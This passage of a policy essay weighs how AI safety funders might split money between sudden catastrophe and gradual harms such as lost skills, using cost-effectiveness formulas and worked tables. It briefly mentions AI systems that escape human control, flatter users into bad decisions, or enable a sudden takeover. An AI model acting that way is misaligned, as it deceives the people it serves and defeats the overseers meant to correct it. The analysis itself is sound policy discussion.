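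The Act's definition of systemic risk narrows the search further. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter explain that a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities at least as great as those of the most advanced models. They expected the rules to apply to only five to 15 companies. Many gradual harms don't need an advanced model. An older, cheaper one can write someone's romantic messages or a junior employee's first drafts, and the harm depends mostly on how many people use it.

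The same experts urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. These are among the few public staffing figures, but they are recommendations and don't show how staff would divide their time between sudden and gradual harms.

Ziosi and colleagues note that the scope chosen at the start of a risk assessment determines which impacts get the most emphasis and whom the assessors consult. They give priority to a safety standard designed to protect people's lives and physical integrity. An assessor who uses such a standard will find it easier to record a poisoning than a gradual loss of political influence.

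The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both kinds of harm. Its chapters on misuse and malfunction include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and its chapter on systemic risks includes effects on jobs and human autonomy. The experts review the evidence for each risk separately, so a funder can use the report to decide what to investigate but not how to divide a budget.

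### What funders have announced

Philanthropic funders publish some figures, but they sort their grants by topic rather than by the speed of the harm. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Much of that research was about detecting and preventing dangerous behaviour by advanced systems. In October 2025 a group of American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a new programme of work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security.

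The second programme averages $100 million a year, so work on slower harms does receive funding. But the two sums can't be turned into a ratio, because the $40 million was for a single call for proposals by a funder with other AI grants, and much of the $500 million may go to useful projects that have little to do with preventing harm. Technical research can also help with both kinds of harm. For example, a method for detecting when an AI system misleads its users could expose a plan to escape human control or an assistant that flatters people into bad decisions.

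### Does worry about one kind crowd out the other?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the common criticism that warnings about existential risk distract people from the damage AI is already doing. Its three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, used news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

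This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which each new fear displaces an old one. It isn't evidence about budgets, because people can worry more about everything at once, while money a foundation spends on one problem isn't available for another. Reading a few headlines in a survey also differs from hearing one message for years, and the participants weren't dividing grants or drafting laws. Finally, the contrast between immediate and existential harms doesn't exactly match the one between gradual and sudden harms.

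Staff time can run short, as it did at the Canadian Museum of Nature, where routine maintenance suffered while the museum planned its new building. An AI company could face this problem if the same engineers had to both test for weapons risks and study how its products affect users.

Work on catastrophe could also increase the total budget, for instance by attracting donors who would otherwise have given nothing to AI safety. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to track the same funders' grants over several years and see whether spending on gradual harms fell when spending on catastrophe rose. A fall alone wouldn't prove that catastrophe work had drawn money away from gradual harms, because a funder might cut both budgets or change its mind about gradual harms for some other reason.

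### Why the largest risk may not deserve the next dollar

The size of a risk shows how much there is to save, but not how much of it a given sum would save. The Canadian Conservation Institute has a quick rule for this, which subtracts the logarithm of a remedy's annual cost from the magnitude of risk (MR):

magnitude of cost-effectiveness = MR − log₁₀(annual cost)

The annual cost is the initial outlay divided by the number of years in the time horizon, plus the yearly running costs. The Institute gives two examples, both over 30 years:

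| | Small repairs | New building |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | $1,000 | $30 million |
| Extra yearly cost | $3,000 | None |
| Annual cost | About $3,033 | $1 million |
| Logarithm of annual cost | 3.5 | 6 |
| MR before the work | 9.5 | 13 |
| Magnitude of cost-effectiveness | 6 | 7 |

The building costs about 330 times as much per year as the repairs, but each dollar spent on it saves ten times as much of the collection's value as a dollar spent on repairs. The rule can therefore show that an expensive remedy is good value. It doesn't help a museum that has only $3,000 and can't raise the rest, because finishing a tenth of the building wouldn't protect any of the collection.

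The rule assumes that the remedy reduces the risk at least tenfold, so that nearly all of the original risk counts as removed. Work on AI safety can rarely be expected to achieve that. In the base case, it would mean reducing the chance of catastrophe within 30 years from 10% to 1%, and no single grant could plausibly do so. Even a company's safeguards may achieve little by themselves, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its measures will protect society only if all the relevant companies provide similar protection.

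For smaller reductions, the Institute uses the exact calculation:

cost-effectiveness = (yearly risk before − yearly risk after) / annual cost

Suppose a foundation can spend ten million dollars a year on either of the two base-case risks. It expects the money to remove 1% of the risk of catastrophe or 10% of the gradual loss. Both percentages are invented for the example.

| | Sudden catastrophe | Gradual loss |
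|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 0.33% of the asset | 0.1% of the asset |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 10% |
| Loss prevented per year | 0.0033% of the asset | 0.01% of the asset |
| Cost-effectiveness by the quick rule | 5.5 | 5 |
| Cost-effectiveness by the exact calculation | 3.5 | 4 |

The quick rule puts the catastrophe first because it is the larger risk. But spending the same money on the gradual loss prevents three times as much harm, so the gradual loss comes first in the exact calculation. The two would be equal if the foundation could remove 3% of the risk of catastrophe instead of 1%.

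The Canadian Conservation Institute ends its manual with advice that seems to contradict this. It says that reducing the biggest risk, even imperfectly, is still the most important thing a museum can do, and it warns against the comfort of fixing many small problems instead. In its example, a fire becomes five times less likely but remains one of the museum's largest risks. The advice is sound when a remedy removes 80% of a risk, as this one does, but much less so when it removes 1%.

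Choosing the percentages is the hardest part of the calculation for AI. Researchers can try a training scheme for young workers in some towns and compare them with other towns, but they can't compare a world that funded a particular piece of safety research with one that didn't. Funders who support only what they can measure would therefore tend to favour work on gradual harms, especially those with good data. This would be an example of Christiano's problem, in which people pursue whatever is easiest to measure. Funders can partly avoid it by asking every applicant to say which step in the path to harm their project would change, and by how much.

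### The first million and the tenth

The best projects in a field usually get money first, so later grants achieve less. Suppose the first million dollars spent on preventing catastrophe saves five units of value and the first million spent on preventing gradual harm saves three. Suppose also that in both fields, each further million saves 20% less than the one before.

| | Preventing catastrophe | Reducing gradual harm |
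|---|---|---|
| 1st million | 5.0 units | 3.0 units |
| 2nd | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3rd | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 4th | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5th | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 6th | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 7th | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A foundation with ten million dollars does best by spending six million on preventing catastrophe and four million on preventing gradual harm, which saves about 27 units. Spending all ten million on catastrophe would save only about 22, even though each of the first few millions does more good there than the same million would do if spent on gradual harm.

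The right split also depends on what other funders have already paid for. If they have covered the first six million dollars of work on catastrophe and nobody has funded work on gradual harm, the same foundation should spend three million on catastrophe and seven million on gradual harm. Its own budget could look lopsided because it would be correcting the balance of the whole field.

The main argument for giving gradual harms more money than they get now is that they are neglected. AI companies' frameworks suggest that the companies neglect these harms, but other institutions work on them under other names. Employment ministries help people who lose their jobs, electoral commissions protect elections, and medical schools decide which skills doctors must keep. Counting only grants labelled "AI safety" would therefore exaggerate the neglect. But few of these institutions are responsible for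 checking whether people are losing influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time.

A small donor has less reason than a large one to split money between the two fields. A gift of $10,000 hardly changes how much the next dollar would achieve in either field, so the donor should normally give all of it to the one that seems better. This holds even when the donor is unsure which field is better, provided they care only about the expected result.

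Returns on additional funding can also rise before they fall. A study that follows the same workers for ten years may produce almost nothing useful if its funding stops after two. A funder who gave each of twenty such studies a tenth of what it needed would have a diverse portfolio but few useful results.

### Measures that affect both kinds of harm

The Canadian Conservation Institute advises assessors to check whether a remedy for one risk also reduces others. For example, better packaging that keeps insects away from an object may also protect it from other damage. Some measures against AI risks work the same way. A hospital that regularly practises working without automated help slows the loss of its doctors' skills and can cope better when a cyberattack shuts its systems down.

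Scoring each risk separately can hide the value of a measure that reduces both. If a measure removes 1% of the risk of catastrophe and 7% of the gradual loss, it prevents 0.0033% + 0.007% = 0.0103% of the asset from being lost each year. That is slightly more than the 0.01% saved by the specialised project, which removes 10% of the gradual loss, but a reviewer who looked only at gradual harm would prefer the specialised project.

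Other remedies reduce one risk but increase another. The Institute's examples include new emergency doors, which make it easier to get people and objects out of a burning museum but can also help thieves. Concentrating control of AI raises the same problem on a much larger scale, because an institution strong enough to stop others from building dangerous systems could also lock in its own rule.

In the earlier register, lock-in through concentrated power has a central expected loss of 0.044% a year. If concentrating control removed 10% of the risk of catastrophe, it would save 0.033% a year. It would then do net harm if it raised the expected loss from lock-in by more than three-quarters, to above 0.077%. If it removed half of the risk of catastrophe, it would do net harm only if the expected loss from lock-in became almost five times as large. Both calculations cover only 30 years, so they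 leave out most of the damage that a permanent regime would do.

Widening access has the opposite effects. Companies can publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and alter it. This makes it harder for one group to control the technology. But Anterola and colleagues point out that it also lets people remove the model's safeguards, which can make misuse more harmful than if the company controlled access.

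Neither concentration nor openness is safe in general, so a funder should look for measures that limit their side effects. Concentrated control would be less dangerous with independent inspectors, courts that can overrule the project's leaders, and a fixed date for its powers to expire. These protections would have to work against people who wanted to keep their power, so a funder shouldn't assume that writing them into law would be enough.

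### Deadlines and further study

A project can deserve money first even if it isn't the most cost-effective. Suppose a foundation can pay for one project this year and one next year. A project on gradual harm would prevent a loss of 0.01% a year if it starts now and 0.009% if it starts next year. A project on catastrophe would prevent a loss of 0.0033% if it starts now and would come too late next year. Funding the catastrophe project first prevents 0.0123% in total, compared with 0.01% for the reverse order.

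Forecasts that AI could surpass the best human researchers in 2027 make this argument stronger for research on controlling such systems. But gradual harms have deadlines too. The Polish study of bowel examinations was possible because the centres had records of how well their doctors performed before AI arrived. Once nearly everyone in a profession uses AI, researchers can no longer measure what its members could do before, so they need to collect such baselines now. Doing so probably costs less than most remedies.

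To decide which risks to treat and which to study, the Canadian Conservation Institute uses a simple table:

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **High MR** | Treat as soon as possible | Review as soon as possible |
| **Low MR** | No action | Review later |

The Institute suggests drawing the line between high and low at an MR of 10 or 11, or wherever it divides the list roughly in half. Assessors can divide the uncertainties similarly.

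Suppose an assessor sets the threshold for high risk at 11 for the AI register and calls a risk uncertain if its low and high estimates are more than a point apart. The assessor would then treat none of the five risks. Sudden catastrophe, lasting gradual loss and lock-in would go under "review as soon as possible", and the other two under "review later". The weapons or cyberattack disaster, which would kill a million people, counts as low only because the asset is so large.

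A museum can often take a year to find out whether its roof is likely to fail before acting, but if the dangerous period for AI starts within a year or two, funders have to act on the large risks while they study them.

The value of a study depends on whether it could change a decision. Suppose a foundation is choosing between two programmes and knows that one would save nine units of value and the other three, but not which. Picking one at random saves six units on average. If the foundation spends a tenth of its budget on a study that reliably identifies the better programme, the remaining money saves 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 units. A study that gave the right answer only 70% of the time would still raise the average slightly, to about 6.5. One that was right less than about 61% of the time wouldn't be worth its cost.

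Research on the chance of a sudden takeover may fall short of even that standard, because one has never happened. Studies of whether lost skills return after a few months of practice could be much more reliable. It may therefore make sense to spend a larger share of the money for gradual harms on measurement, and a larger share of the money for catastrophe on safeguards that would be useful under many estimates of the risk.

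### Concentrate, shift or split?

The case for concentrating on catastrophe is that the harm would be vast and irreversible, and that there is probably little time to prevent it. The work may also be easier to direct. A handful of companies build the most advanced systems, so a better method of controlling them could spread quickly, whereas reducing a gradual harm may require changes in thousands of schools, hospitals and firms.

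More money for preventing catastrophe may not help much if the obstacle is a shortage of ideas, qualified researchers or willingness to slow down. A funder who can't explain how a grant would change the chance of catastrophe has little reason to expect even a 1% reduction. That companies already cover catastrophe in their frameworks is a weaker argument against more funding, because Stelling and colleagues gave those frameworks low scores. A company can list a danger and still lack a convincing way to prevent it.

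The case for shifting money towards gradual harms is that companies leave most of them out of their frameworks, some of the damage is visible, and researchers can often check whether a remedy works. This case is strongest for limited harms such as lost skills, and much weaker for the permanent loss of human influence. That loss would do far more damage, but the 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges that it is unclear what anyone could do about it, and a project isn't necessarily good just because it is the first to address a neglected problem.

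These arguments support a modest shift towards work on slow harms, not a large one. Baseline measurements, long-term studies and trials of ways to preserve human skills could begin at once, and their results would show whether bigger programmes were worth funding. Funders could take the money from the weakest projects on catastrophe without cutting urgent research on control. If the early trials failed, the loss would be small.

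A third approach starts from the moral disagreement between people who care mainly about the long-term future and people who care mainly about those now alive. Open Philanthropy adopted what it called *worldview diversification*, which means putting substantial money behind each moral outlook it finds plausible. The alternative is to combine the two views in a single calculation, which would require a common unit. If a foundation simply counted everyone who might ever live, the long-term view would nearly always win, even if the foundation thought that view unlikely to be correct.

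Dividing a budget between the two views protects a foundation from staking everything on one contested theory, but it can be wasteful. Suppose a foundation splits ten million dollars equally. Each view's favourite project would achieve ten units of what that view values if it received the full sum, and nothing that the other view values, so with half the money each achieves five. If a joint project costing the full ten million would achieve seven units by both standards, the equal split is worse by both. Foundations should therefore let the advocates of each view pool their money. Measures that reduce both sudden and gradual harm are the obvious candidates for joint funding.
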